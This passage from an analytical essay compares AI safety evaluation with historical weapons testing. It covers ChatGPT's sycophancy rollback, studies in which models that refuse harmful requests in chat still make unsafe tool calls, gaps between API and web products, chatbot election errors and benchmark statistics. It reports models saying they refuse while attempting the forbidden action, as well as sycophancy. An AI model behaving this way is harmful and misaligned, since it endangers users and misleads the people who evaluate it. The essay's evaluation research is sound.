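OpenAI's rollback of ChatGPT may be the closest parallel to a waiver. The late-March version it restored was also sycophantic, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, and Sam Altman, the chief executive, had said publicly that the last couple of updates had this fault. OpenAI accepted the known weakness because going back further would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding, much as the French army kept issuing Chauchats with poor magazines because it needed the guns. The Times found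 nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, but it did not sort them by version, so we cannot tell from them how much harm this decision caused.

One reasonable objection to the comparison is that an army can say what a gun is for, but nobody can do the same for ChatGPT. OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, noted that 500 million people used the product each week and that no single default personality could suit them all. Lambert wonders whether the withdrawn update was a better assistant for most purposes and failed only at personal reflection and debate. If so, a reviewer could have approved it for general use and been right about most conversations.

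This is a strong argument against tying an approval to one intended use, but a much weaker one against recording which uses the tests covered. A company can record that it has tested a model for coding and health questions but not as a confidant. It can then watch for growth in the untested uses. This is easier for a company that holds its users' conversations than it was for an army with guns spread along a front, though it reduces users' privacy. OpenAI did search conversations at the time, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that its investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, not yet for psychological distress.

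### From chat to tools

Developers make some changes of use themselves, so they don't need to monitor for them. A company may test a model as a chat assistant and then connect it to tools, which are functions that let it place a trade, say, or open a patient's record. The model is then an agent, and if it fails to refuse a harmful request, it can act on the request as well as write a response. Most tests of whether models refuse harmful requests still examine only what the models write.

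*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) measured how well refusals carry over from plain chat to tool use. Its 2,304 prompts came in matched groups of three, set in finance, healthcare, education and law. Each group presented the same request in plain chat, with tools available, and with tools plus more pressure in the wording. Half the groups were harmless, leaving 384 harmful groups for each of five openly available models. Twenty fixed rules determined whether a tool call counted as unsafe, for example because it asked for protected data or lacked a required authorisation. The rules wrongly flagged between 1.4 and 3.4 percent of harmless runs, depending on the model, so false alarms explain little of the result.

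The table shows the share of harmful requests each model refused in chat, and the share of those refused requests that led to an unsafe call when the model had tools and the wording added no pressure.

| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe tool call on a request refused in chat |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 75% | 52% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 29% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 23% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% |
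| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% |

A tester who had seen only the chat results would have rated Qwen and Llama about equally safe. With tools, Qwen made an unsafe call on more than half of the requests it had refused in chat, over twice Llama's rate. Command R looks best, but it called a tool on only 11 percent of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. It also tended not to use tools for harmless requests, so its good result probably reflects how rarely it used tools.

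Safety reminders in the system prompt lowered the rate for every model. Gemma's fell from 25 to 3 percent, but Qwen's fell only from 63 to 39 percent. Adding pressure to the wording raised the rate for Qwen and Mistral and made little difference to the others.

These figures count refusals in chat that failed to carry over to tool use, but leave out requests that a model accepted in chat and handled safely with tools, so they do not show that tools made every model more dangerous overall. Across all the harmful requests, only Qwen and Llama made unsafe calls more often than they had failed to refuse in chat. That comparison is rough, because a model with tools can also write a harmful answer without calling one. Gupta and colleagues also reworded the requests to mention the tools, so the wording may account for part of the gap.

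Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026), in *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*, made a fairer comparison with stronger models. They gave 11 models harmful requests that paired a picture with a question, and scored refusals the same way with and without tools for tasks such as zooming in or reading text in the picture. Every model refused less often with tools on all three benchmarks. On average, failures to refuse rose by 5.7 percentage points. They rose from 20.8 to 25.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.7 and from 14.6 to 16.8 percent for GPT-5.4. When the researchers replaced the zoom tool with a fake that returned the original picture, the failure rate hardly changed, so using a tool seems to matter more than what it returns.

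A rise of about six points is much less alarming than Qwen's 52 percent. The four models that did best without tools also did best with them. For these models, the chat result was useful but too optimistic.

The software around a model can matter more to safety than the model itself. In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026) put four GPT models inside five systems built for scientific work and gave each combination 50 harmful chemistry requests, three times each. On its own, GPT-5.2 gave at least one harmful answer to 2 percent of the plainly worded requests. That rose to 24 percent inside a system called Biomni and 72 percent inside DrugAgent, but did not change inside a third system, STELLA. The newest model, GPT-6-Luna, showed no rise in any of the five systems when the requests were plainly worded, although deliberate attacks still worked more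 often than on the model alone. This is some evidence that developers are closing the gap between testing and deployment, at least for plainly worded requests.

Researchers can partly explain why refusals weaken. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Specifications Matter*, gave Llama 3.1 8B the same harmful requests in two settings and found that it refused 58 percent as a chatbot and 3 percent as an agent. They traced much of the change to the structured format, written for software, in which developers describe tools to a model. They measured how well an internal signal linked to refusal separated harmful requests from harmless ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The score was 0.93 in chat and 0.74 with the tool descriptions added. It was 0.89 when they rewrote the descriptions as ordinary text, and 0.78 when they kept the layout but replaced the words with nonsense.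 This may be because training has taught models to treat the layout as a cue to act.

*Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) fits this account. Three models refused about as often as before when told they were agents, but less often when given tools. The internal signal cannot be the whole explanation, however. When Gupta and colleagues restored a similar signal to its chat level, most of the unsafe calls remained in four of their five models.

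Training on written refusals sometimes does carry over to tool calls. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) reports a small pilot in which several models were trained, with one run each, on 80 harmful requests paired with refusals and 80 harmless ones paired with normal answers. In three cases, the models then made fewer harmful tool calls and still handled harmless requests properly. Others stopped calling tools on harmless requests as well. These results suggest that developers need to test whether the training carries over.

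Lee and colleagues recommend repeating safety tests on the complete agent whenever the model, its instructions, its tools or the software that coordinates them changes. Developers change these often, but at least one such test was quick and inexpensive. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) reports about 17,500 runs across six leading models, and running the models cost roughly $120 and took two days. All six sometimes refused in writing while attempting the forbidden action, though the scenarios were mostly hostile, so the rates are a poor guide to ordinary use.

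Sometimes the use in service differs from the tested use only in how long the task lasts. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that could work unsupervised for very long periods. The company's existing evaluations, which suited shorter tasks, had missed unwanted behaviour that appeared once staff began to use the model. Because OpenAI had limited it to monitored internal use, the company could pause access and build new tests from the failures before restoring access.

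## When the article tested is not the article issued

Sometimes the product changes after testing while its use stays the same. A factory may build something slightly different from the gun that passed, or a company may test a model and then release it inside software the testers never used. The Chauchat that France made for the American army probably failed in this way, though the evidence is less complete than the gun's reputation suggests.

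### A French gun for an American cartridge

The United States entered the war in April 1917 with 1,453 machine guns of four different types, according to Forgotten Weapons' *30-06 M1918 American Chauchat*, and looked to France for more. In June, Springfield Armory tested the French Chauchat and liked it enough to ask about a version for the American .30-06 rifle cartridge. After another test in August, the Americans ordered 25,000 guns in their own calibre. Gladiator, whose work on the French gun was already uneven, delivered 18,000 of them, or about 19,000 by American Rifleman's count.

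The new .30-06 cartridge required a new barrel, a different magazine, a modified magazine well and a repositioned foregrip, according to American Rifleman's *The American Chauchat* (2020). The new magazine was a straight 16-round box without the big opening in the side of the old one, so mud could not get in as easily. Laemlein thinks the .30-06 was too powerful for such a flimsy gun.

The worst fault was in the chamber, the part of the barrel that holds the cartridge as it fires. Demaison and Buffetaut found that the Gladiator factory had not cut the chambers deep enough. The error was slight, but when the gun grew hot, the fired case stuck and the gun stopped firing. Nobody has established how the mistake happened.

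American inspectors rejected as many as 40 percent of the guns, and the ones they accepted also performed poorly. On 8 September 1918 the Automatic Arms Section of the American Expeditionary Forces, the American army in France, recorded that nine divisions had the .30-calibre gun and another eighteen had the French one. It called the .30-calibre gun "not at all satisfactory" and reported that cartridges stuck in the chamber "after the gun becomes slightly hot". The army had issued it as an emergency weapon and planned to withdraw it as soon as enough Browning Automatic Rifles, a new American design, arrived.

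Several divisions had brought Brownings to France. General John Pershing, the American commander, ordered most of these divisions to exchange them for .30-calibre Chauchats. He wanted to hold the Brownings back until he could equip most of his army with them, and he feared that the Germans would capture one and copy it.

The June test could not have revealed the bad chambers, because it used a French gun in the French calibre. The August test is harder to judge, because the accounts give neither the number of guns nor the number of rounds fired. The guns in that test may have had correct chambers, which Gladiator then failed to reproduce. Or they may also have had short chambers, and the testers may have stopped before the barrels grew hot. Only the first explanation would mean that the guns tested in August differed from those issued. It is also the more likely one, because a gun that stuck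 when slightly hot would probably have failed any serious firing test.

The inspectors are harder to excuse. A high rejection rate suggests they were strict in some respects, but a gun with a short chamber could apparently pass. Perhaps they fired only a few rounds from each gun. With a suitable gauge, they could have found a short chamber without firing the gun.

### Did the gun reach the front?

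Laemlein writes that the army issued very few .30-calibre Chauchats, but the record he quotes lists nine divisions that had them. Both may be true, since Forgotten Weapons reports that, as far as anyone can tell today, American units mostly trained with the .30-calibre gun and exchanged it for the French one when they went to the front.

The September record fits this account. It shows that nine divisions in France had the gun and that somebody had fired it enough to find the fault, which could have happened on a training range. Photographs also support the account, since all known pictures and film of American troops with a Chauchat show the French model with the half-moon magazine. Missing photographs are usually weak evidence, but if nine divisions had fought with the .30-calibre gun, somebody would probably have photographed one.

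Italy may be an exception. A reader of Forgotten Weapons says that the army verifiably issued the .30-calibre gun to the 332nd Infantry Regiment, which very likely used it at the battle of Vittorio Veneto. So centurion's claim that it never saw active service may be slightly too strong. Still, few Americans seem to have carried this version into battle, so its failures there can't explain much of the Chauchat's bad reputation among veterans, though stories from training camps may explain more.

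### Firing the survivors

Modern shooters have had a hard time reproducing the fault. Ian McCollum of Forgotten Weapons expected cases to stick as soon as his own gun got warm, but in *M1918 Chauchat* he reports no extraction problems and many failures to feed. The magazines had closed sides, unlike the French ones, but their thin metal made them just as flimsy, and their lips were even worse. He could not safely load more than 13 rounds into any of them.

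In Forgotten Weapons' *Mythbusting with the .30-06 American Chauchat*, Ian McCollum fired 120 rounds. After 110, the gun began to stop occasionally while he held the trigger down, and he ended the test to avoid damaging it. Another surviving gun worked well for Martin Morgan of American Rifleman, as long as he loaded only 11 or 12 rounds at a time. The magazine suggests that the Chauchat's reputation may need another look.

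These tests are weak evidence against the 1918 complaint. McCollum used modern steel-cased ammunition in the reliability test and thought it might be slightly underpowered, which he expected to help the gun. Morgan used hand-loaded cartridges and took care not to let the gun overheat, but heat was what had made the cases stick. Two guns are also too small a sample of a production run of 18,000, especially one so uneven that inspectors rejected up to 40 percent. Both shooters may have guns with good chambers. Still, their results suggest that not every .30-calibre Chauchat was hopeless, and that the magazine was a separate, serious problem.

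### The M16 and its ammunition

A rifle can also pass with one kind of ammunition and then go into service with another. In *M16 Rifle System Reliability and Quality Assurance Evaluation* (July 1968), Bruno, Krause and colleagues compiled the American army's test data on the M16, its rifle in the Vietnam War. In acceptance tests, which used only cartridges with ball powder (named for its round grains), the rifles averaged 1,922 rounds per malfunction. In Panama, where testers imitated conditions in South Vietnam, the average was 296. The Panama testers also used a powder called IMR, and the rifles averaged 512 rounds per malfunction with ball powder and 208 with IMR. The powder made a large difference, but even with ball powder the rifles malfunctioned almost four times as often in Panama as in the acceptance tests.

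Ball powder made the M16 fire about 113 rounds a minute faster than IMR did. Firing too slowly led to failures to feed, and firing too fast led to failures to extract or eject, so a change of powder could replace one kind of stoppage with another. Measured by rounds fired before the first malfunction, the M16 did worst in the swamp with IMR and on the beach with ball powder. It did best in the rain forest, where the older M14 did worst. The army's endurance tests had found no difference between the powders, but most of the rifles that fired IMR in those tests had an older buffer, the part that cushions the bolt, so the tests did not isolate the effect of the powder. The manufacturer had also adjusted the rifles during the tests, which soldiers in the field could not expect. Bruno and colleagues still judged the M16 basically reliable, about as good as the M14, but they found that the army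 did not regularly test the rifle and its ammunition together.

### What a product adds to a model

AI testers often leave out the same kind of test. They usually run benchmarks on the model through the API, without most of the instructions, web search, other tools, filters and memory that a product adds.

These additions can make a product safer than the bare model, as a filter may when it catches a harmful reply, or more dangerous, as a tool may when it lets the model act on a harmful request. So a test of the bare model doesn't establish the best or worst case for the product.

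The difference also affects tests of what a model can do. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* cites evidence that supplying a missing tool often improves an agent's performance by more than 10 percent, and that agents in cybersecurity tests keep improving as testers let them process more text. An evaluator who gives a model poor tools and limits how much text it can process may therefore conclude that it can't carry out an attack that a better-equipped product could. Further training by a company can also make its model perform worse inside the openly available software that outside testers tend to use, in which case their tests would underestimate the product.

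Even reconstructing the instructions a tested agent received can be hard, because they come from the benchmark, the surrounding software and the company that supplies the model. These instructions sometimes conflict.

AI products also change after the test. A rifle stays much as the army issued it, apart from wear and repairs, but a company can change the model behind a web page overnight for every user, possibly without announcing it. Even a new system prompt can change how a model behaves, which is why OpenAI tried one first when GPT-4o became sycophantic.

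### ChatGPT through the API and on the web

*What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) tests whether GPT-5.3 Instant answers differently through OpenAI's API and through the ChatGPT website, although the model is supposed to be the same. The researchers used 198 questions from BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, and 203 from SafetyBench, which covers seven kinds of safety problem. A typical BBQ question describes a grandfather and his grandson trying to book a taxi by phone and asks which of them was uncomfortable with the phone. The right answer is that nobody can tell from the description. The researchers asked every question three times by each route with web search on and three times with it off, collecting 4,812 answers within one week.

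The table shows the share of correct answers.

| Benchmark and search setting | API | ChatGPT website |
|---|---|---|
| BBQ, search off | 81.9% | 79.1% |
| BBQ, search on | 77.8% | 75.9% |
| SafetyBench, search off | 88.5% | 85.9% |
| SafetyBench, search on | 80.6% | 84.4% |

The gaps between the two routes are small, and on BBQ they could be due to chance. Encarnación and colleagues overstate the SafetyBench gap when they describe the website, with search off, as about half as likely as the API to be correct. In their statistical model, the website's *odds* of answering a given question correctly were about half the API's, but the website was correct 85.9 percent of the time and the API 88.5 percent.

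The search setting affected the results more than the route did, so a tester who recorded the route but not the search setting would have left out the more important fact. Turning search on lowered the API's SafetyBench score by almost eight points and reversed the ranking of the two routes.

Individual answers also differed even when scores were similar. With search off, two API answers to the same BBQ question disagreed 8.9 percent of the time, two website answers 10 percent, and an API answer and a website answer 13 percent. The route seems to matter, but most of this disagreement would have occurred without any change of route. A benchmark that runs each question only once can't separate the effect of the route from the variation between repeated answers.

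The sources differed far more. With search on, only 4 percent of the web pages cited for a given question appeared through both the API and the website. There is no matching figure for how much the API's sources changed from one run to the next, so some of the difference may be ordinary variation. With search off, the API gave an answer with no explanation in 39 percent of its SafetyBench replies, compared with 1.5 percent on the website. A person asking for advice would notice the missing explanations, which a benchmark that scores only the chosen option doesn't measure.

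The audit provides little evidence about filters or refusals. The model declined to answer only six times, on four BBQ questions, and it refused three of those questions in just one run each. Encarnación and colleagues argue that a safeguard is useless if a user can get past it by asking again. That is reasonable, but six refusals are too few to show how often asking again works. The questions were multiple-choice and mostly harmless to answer, so there was little for the filters to block.

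The researchers used the website without logging in, which ruled out personal memory. They cite an earlier comparison by Wang, Ho and Koyejo, which found differences between the API and logged-in users on a set of 13 prompts. The gap for ordinary users may therefore be wider than the table shows. The audit covers only one company's model in one week, so other products could show larger gaps or none.

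### Seven chatbots and the midterm elections

Before the American midterm elections of November 2026, a dispute over a test of chatbots was about the same question. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good had commissioned a study of how seven AI products answered voters' questions. The products were ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two AI features of Google Search. The researchers took their questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions. Gardner (2026) reported in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that by late October they had analysed 151,872 answers about 63 close races.

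In an October sample, 13.9 percent of the answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9 percent could have led someone to make a mistake such as missing a deadline or going to vote on the wrong day. About a third of Claude's answers on voting contained outdated or inaccurate information, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's.

NPR, the American public radio network, covered the study on 2 November in McQue's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026). The companies' replies appear in Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of the NPR story. Michael Aciman, an Anthropic spokesman, said that some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active, because the researchers did part of their work through an API. The nonprofit answered that it had separately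 compared Claude's API and web answers and found them comparable.

Aciman's objection is fair in principle. A safeguard that sends voters to an official website, for example, could stop a wrong deadline from reaching them, and a test that bypassed it would make Claude look worse than it is. But he said only that some safeguards may have been inactive, and Bot Mutiny's summary doesn't identify them. Anthropic could have settled this by running the same questions on its own website and publishing the results.

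The nonprofit's reply is better evidence, since it at least describes a comparison, but "comparable" is vague without figures. It could mean that the error rates were similar or that the answers matched, and the ChatGPT audit suggests that error rates can be similar even when the answers differ. It also matters whether Claude could search the web by both routes, because without search a model may repeat a deadline from an earlier election. The study counted about ten citations per answer across all seven products, so searching was clearly common, but we can't infer what Claude did from that average.

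Even so, the poor result for Claude is probably right. In the ChatGPT audit, changing the route moved accuracy by less than four points. To match ChatGPT's result in the study, Claude would have had to score more than 20 points higher on the web than it did in the study. A difference that large is possible for a different product and a different kind of question, but the testers' comparison gives some reason to doubt it.

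The API is also a product that other companies build services on, and people who use those services may not get the safeguards on Anthropic's website either. An error rate measured through the API is a real finding about those services, even if it is only indirect evidence about the website.

The products were also changing during the test. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) announced on 20 October that official information on registration, deadlines and polling places was now available in ChatGPT. The organisation Democracy Works compiles this information with state and local election officials. If the feature was new that week, the October sample may combine answers from two versions of ChatGPT. Aciman said that Anthropic had recently changed the default instructions on its website to improve Claude's answers to requests for voting advice, and Microsoft said it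 had improved Copilot's election answers. The published error rates may have been out of date by election day.

### What a test report has to name

A model's name is not enough to identify what somebody tested. "Claude" could mean the website or the API, and "GPT-5.3 Instant" could mean a system with or without search. For a result to apply to a product, testers need to report which version of the model they used, on what dates, and how they accessed it. They should also state whether they were logged in, whether memory was on, and which tools, search functions and filters were active. They should include any system prompt they wrote. For an agent, they should also report the limits on time and text and the software that ran it.

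The report should also state how many times the testers asked each question and how much the answers varied. Encarnación and colleagues recommend this, and also recommend reporting refusals and cited sources separately from accuracy. Otherwise, a model that sometimes refuses a dangerous request and sometimes answers it can get the same score as one that behaves consistently.

Outside testers can't supply all of this. They usually don't know the product's full instructions or which filters are running, and they may not hear about updates. Encarnación and colleagues could identify their API model only as "gpt-5.3-chat-latest", a label that suggests the model behind it may change. An honest report would list such unknowns, and a company that wants to rely on the result would have to fill them in.

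Testing the finished product is also harder than testing through the API. To question the ChatGPT website thousands of times, Encarnación and colleagues had to automate web browsers, route their traffic through changing addresses and space out their requests. This difficulty helps explain why so many evaluations use the API, even when their conclusions are about a chatbot. In January 2026, the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published draft guidelines for benchmark tests. Encarnación and colleagues warn that if such tests rely on the API and on accuracy alone, they will miss most of the differences found in their audit. The researchers suggest that companies or governments give outsiders a stable way to test the chat products directly.

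Even from a full description, nobody can tell which later changes are harmless. A new colour for the website should not invalidate a safety test, but a new search tool might. Bruno and colleagues' answer for the M16 was to test new and stored samples of rifles, magazines and ammunition together at regular intervals, partly to catch the effects of engineering changes. An AI company could do the same with its finished product, without having to predict which changes matter, by repeating a fixed set of questions after every update and looking for answers that had changed.

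## Conditions and rare failures that tests leave out

Repeating a test after every update will not reveal a fault that appears only in conditions the test leaves out.

### The arithmetic of a missing condition

To predict how often a product will fail, we can divide its use into conditions, such as clean and muddy firing for a gun. The overall failure rate is the average of the rates in those conditions, weighted by how often each condition occurs:

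failure rate in use = sum over all conditions of (how often the condition occurs × failure rate in that condition)

Here is an example with invented numbers. A gun stops on 0.2 percent of rounds when it is clean and on 10 percent when it is muddy. Testers fire it only when it is clean, but soldiers fire 40 percent of their rounds when it is muddy.

| Condition | Stoppages per round | Share of trial | Share of service |
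|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.2% | 100% | 60% |
| Muddy | 10% | 0% | 40% |
| Overall stoppage rate | | 0.2% | 4.12% |

In service, clean firing contributes 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 percentage points to the stoppage rate and muddy firing contributes 0.4 × 10 = 4 points, for a total of 4.12 percent. The same gun stops about twenty times as often as it did in the trial because the conditions have changed, which is a simple example of distribution shift.

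Firing more rounds from a clean gun would give a more precise stoppage rate for clean guns, but it would not show how often a muddy gun stops. After 5,000 clean rounds, the usual 95 percent margin of error would put the rate between about 0.08 and 0.32 percent, and after 500,000, between 0.19 and 0.21 percent. Fifty rounds from a muddy gun would be far more useful, because about five would cause stoppages and the chance of seeing none is only half a percent.

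A test that includes every condition in the wrong proportions is easier to correct than one that leaves a condition out. If one round in ten had been muddy, the trial would have shown a stoppage rate of 1.18 percent. Anyone who later learned how much mud there was at the front could have worked out the 4.12 percent, as long as the testers had counted clean and muddy stoppages separately. With no muddy rounds, there is no muddy stoppage rate to put into the formula. Kaur makes the general point that a clean result on test inputs sets no upper limit on the failure rate in use unless we assume something about how the two are related, because all the failures might come from a kind of input the test never included.

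The same weighting can make benchmark scores more informative. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) propose multiplying how often a model fails to refuse a type of harmful request by how common that type is in real conversations. Claude 3 Haiku, an old Anthropic model, refused 97.8 percent of a benchmark's requests about self-harm and 95.1 percent of its hateful or toxic ones. Hateful requests were also nearly three times as common as self-harm requests in a collection of real chats. By this estimate, Haiku would comply with a hateful request about once in 15,000 queries and with a self-harm request about once in 90,000, a sixfold difference that the refusal rates alone don't show.

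The estimate assumes that real requests are about as hard to refuse as those in the benchmark. It also treats a hateful joke and a method of suicide as equally bad, so Yu and colleagues want testers to weigh severity as well as frequency.

### How much a clean result proves

Even a test in the right conditions can be too small to reveal rare failures. If *n* independent tests produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95 percent confidence. This shortcut is called the rule of three, which Kaur traces to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

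The rule estimates the highest failure rate at which a product would still have a reasonable chance of passing, taken here as 5 percent. If the product fails at a rate *p*, the chance of *n* clean results in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 percent and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

In January 1913 two Chauchats fired 5,000 rounds between them without a major failure. Taken at face value, this result is consistent with a failure rate of 3 in 5,000, or one major failure in about 1,700 rounds. At that rate, a gun team carrying 848 rounds would have a 40 percent chance of at least one major failure before using them up.

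Even that overstates what the trial showed, because the rule requires independent tests and the rounds came from only two guns. Every round from one gun went through the same barrel and chamber, so for a fault that varies from gun to gun, such as the short chambers of the American version, the trial amounted to two tests. The rule doesn't work for so few tests, but the full formula shows that two good guns are compatible with up to 78 percent of all guns being bad.

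Benchmark prompts are often not independent either. Designers tend to write them as variations on a few templates, and a model that refuses one variation will probably refuse the next. Kaur uses a standard approximate correction that divides the number of prompts by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of prompts in each family and *ρ* is the correlation between responses within a family, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With families of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 1,000 prompts are equivalent to about 294 independent ones. Nobody knows the correlation for the 1913 trial, but with 2,500 rounds per gun, even a correlation of 0.01 would make the 5,000 rounds equivalent to about 190 independent ones.

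What testers count also matters. Anthropic reported that its Claude 2 model gave a response worse than a standard refusal on four of 328 test prompts. But it had collected five responses to each prompt, and it did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. Kaur points out that users receive responses, so we would need that number to judge the model's behavior in deployment.

Suppose a model completes a benchmark of 1,000 independent prompts without a failure. Its failure rate could still be as high as 0.3 percent. If the product handles ten million conversations a day, and those conversations resemble the benchmark, that rate would allow 30,000 failures a day. But most safety prompts ask for something harmful, which few users do. If one conversation in a thousand is of that kind, the limit is 30 failures a day from those conversations, and the benchmark sets no limit on failures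 in the rest.

Some failures are too rare to find this way. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, testers who run 1 million have a 90 percent chance of missing it. The product with 10 million conversations a day would produce it about once a day. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing it before release, the testers would need about 30 million conversations.

Tests can also miss rare kinds of users. *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) cites an OpenAI estimate that 0.07 percent of weekly ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. That would be about 630,000 of 900 million users, but a random sample of a thousand would miss all of them about half the time. The definition is broad, and people have delusions without chatbots, so the figure is a poor measure of how many people ChatGPT has harmed.

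Testers can often avoid enormous samples by seeking out conditions likely to cause failures, as with the fifty muddy rounds. Kaur illustrates this with an invented red-team campaign that succeeds against 90 percent of unsafe models and 10 percent of acceptable ones. If the campaign is unsuccessful against a model, the odds that the model is unsafe fall ninefold. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to lower the odds as much, if an unsafe model failed once per thousand prompts and an acceptable model failed half as often.

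But the campaign has to distinguish unsafe models from acceptable ones. If it succeeded against 85 percent of acceptable models too, one failed attempt would shift the odds by only a third. An expert who sends a hundred messages, each adapted to the last reply, has run only one test. Few laboratories publish how often their red-teamers succeed against a model known to be unsafe, so outsiders usually can't tell how much evidence a failed attack provides.

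### What safety benchmarks cover

Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 AI safety benchmarks and sorted them by whether people were aware of the risks being tested and how well they understood them. By their count, 170 (81 percent) test risks the designers already knew about, with triggers chosen in advance. Another 33 test for new forms of a risk that people already expect. Five cover problems that researchers have documented elsewhere but rarely include in safety testing, and two test for failures that nobody had foreseen.

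Few benchmarks test for unforeseen problems, which isn't surprising, since it is hard to write a test for something nobody has thought of. It is more worrying that only five cover documented but neglected problems, because these include distribution shift and harms that fall mainly on vulnerable people. In 1913, mud would have been in this second group, since every soldier knew about it but the Chauchat's trials apparently left it out.

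Only 34 percent of the benchmarks are explicit about which risks they cover. Fixing this would be easy and would help readers notice a missing condition before they treat a good score as proof of safety.

The review also found that 79 percent of the benchmarks rely mainly or entirely on pass/fail rates. Only 36 distinguish degrees of harm, and 14 of those give a principled reason for their scale. On a pass/fail count, a bent magazine would count the same as the April 1912 failure, in which a cartridge went off before the bolt had locked.

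Benchmarks also go out of date, and their makers seldom update them. Of the five developers Li and colleagues interviewed between November 2025 and January 2026, only one regularly updated a benchmark. That developer expected published prompts to end up in the training data of new models, so they gave each dataset an estimated expiry date. The developer had also seen bad advice about weight-loss drugs such as Ozempic become common online, a change that older prompts would miss.

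The other four developers had not updated their benchmarks and had no plans to. Updating costs money and needs fresh data, which the developer working on mental health found hard to get. Another developer had meant to maintain a benchmark but never learned whether anyone was using it. The group is too small to show how common this is, but the reasons they gave would apply to almost any academic benchmark. Companies with user logs have much better information about what their tests leave out.

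### Patients instead of exam questions

Medical exam questions describe the symptoms clearly and require only an answer, so they don't test whether a person at home can decide what to mention, understand the reply and choose what to do.

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested how much this matters. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common conditions and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors, who had not seen the intended answers, listed the conditions each scenario suggested. The researchers then recruited 1,298 British adults and randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group. People in the control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted health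 website. Each person dealt with up to two scenarios, giving 600 responses per group.

When the researchers gave the full scenarios directly to the models, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9 percent of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5 percent of the time. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people using the models.

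In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66 to 73 percent of conversations, partly because people had not told them enough. In 16 of 30 transcripts the researchers read closely, the first message left out information needed for the right answer, and the person added more symptoms later in only seven of those. People also often failed to pick the right suggestion. The models offered an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct, and the participants' final lists were only slightly more accurate.

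The models also made mistakes of their own. Two people sent very similar descriptions of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain that needs emergency treatment. One got the right advice and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

The drop from 94.9 to under 34.5 percent may partly reflect how answers were scored. An answer counted as correct if any condition it named was on the doctors' list, with no penalty for wrong guesses. This favoured longer lists, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. The decision about what care to seek matters more for safety, and the gap there was much smaller. The models alone chose correctly 56.3 percent of the time, while people using them did so less than 44.2 percent of the time, about as often as the control group. All the groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

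The usual substitutes for human testing would not have predicted these results. Bean and colleagues gave the models 236 medical exam questions on the same conditions. In several cases a model scored above 80 percent on the questions for a scenario while its users scored below 20 percent. The researchers also had GPT-4o play the patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7 percent of the time, but they struggled with different scenarios than real people did. The simulated patients were also too consistent, as their choice of care was either always right or always wrong in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario.

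*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns against treating one trial as evidence about AI in general, and this trial's data are now old. Bean and colleagues collected them between August and October 2024. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and retired it in 2026. In January 2026, a month before the trial was published, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* describes as a feature meant to give health guidance directly to the public. The trial's 34.5 percent figure should not be applied to ChatGPT Health, which launched more than a year after the data were collected.

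The causes of these failures may persist in newer models. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks, but say it is unclear whether users will benefit. A model that asks better questions could recover much of what people leave out. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) proposes testing whether a model does this and whether it corrects a patient's unsafe plan. It cites a classic study of 80 new hospital outpatients, in which doctors' diagnoses based on the referral letter and the patient's history matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases. Taking a history is thus a large part of diagnosis, but in an exam question the model is given the history and doesn't have to take it.

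Even Bean and colleagues' participants had some of this work done for them, since they read a description of somebody else's symptoms. Patients have to find the words themselves, but they know how they feel and have more at stake than the £2.25 the participants received. It is hard to say whether real patients would do better or worse.

By the formula, this omission is more serious than leaving out mud in the invented example. In that example, 40 percent of firing happened in mud, but nearly everyone who asks a chatbot about their own health has to describe the problem first, and the exam questions never test that step.

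### Long conversations

Most safety tests are also short. In August 2025, after people in acute crises had used ChatGPT, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that parts of a model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but give an answer that breaks its rules after many more messages.

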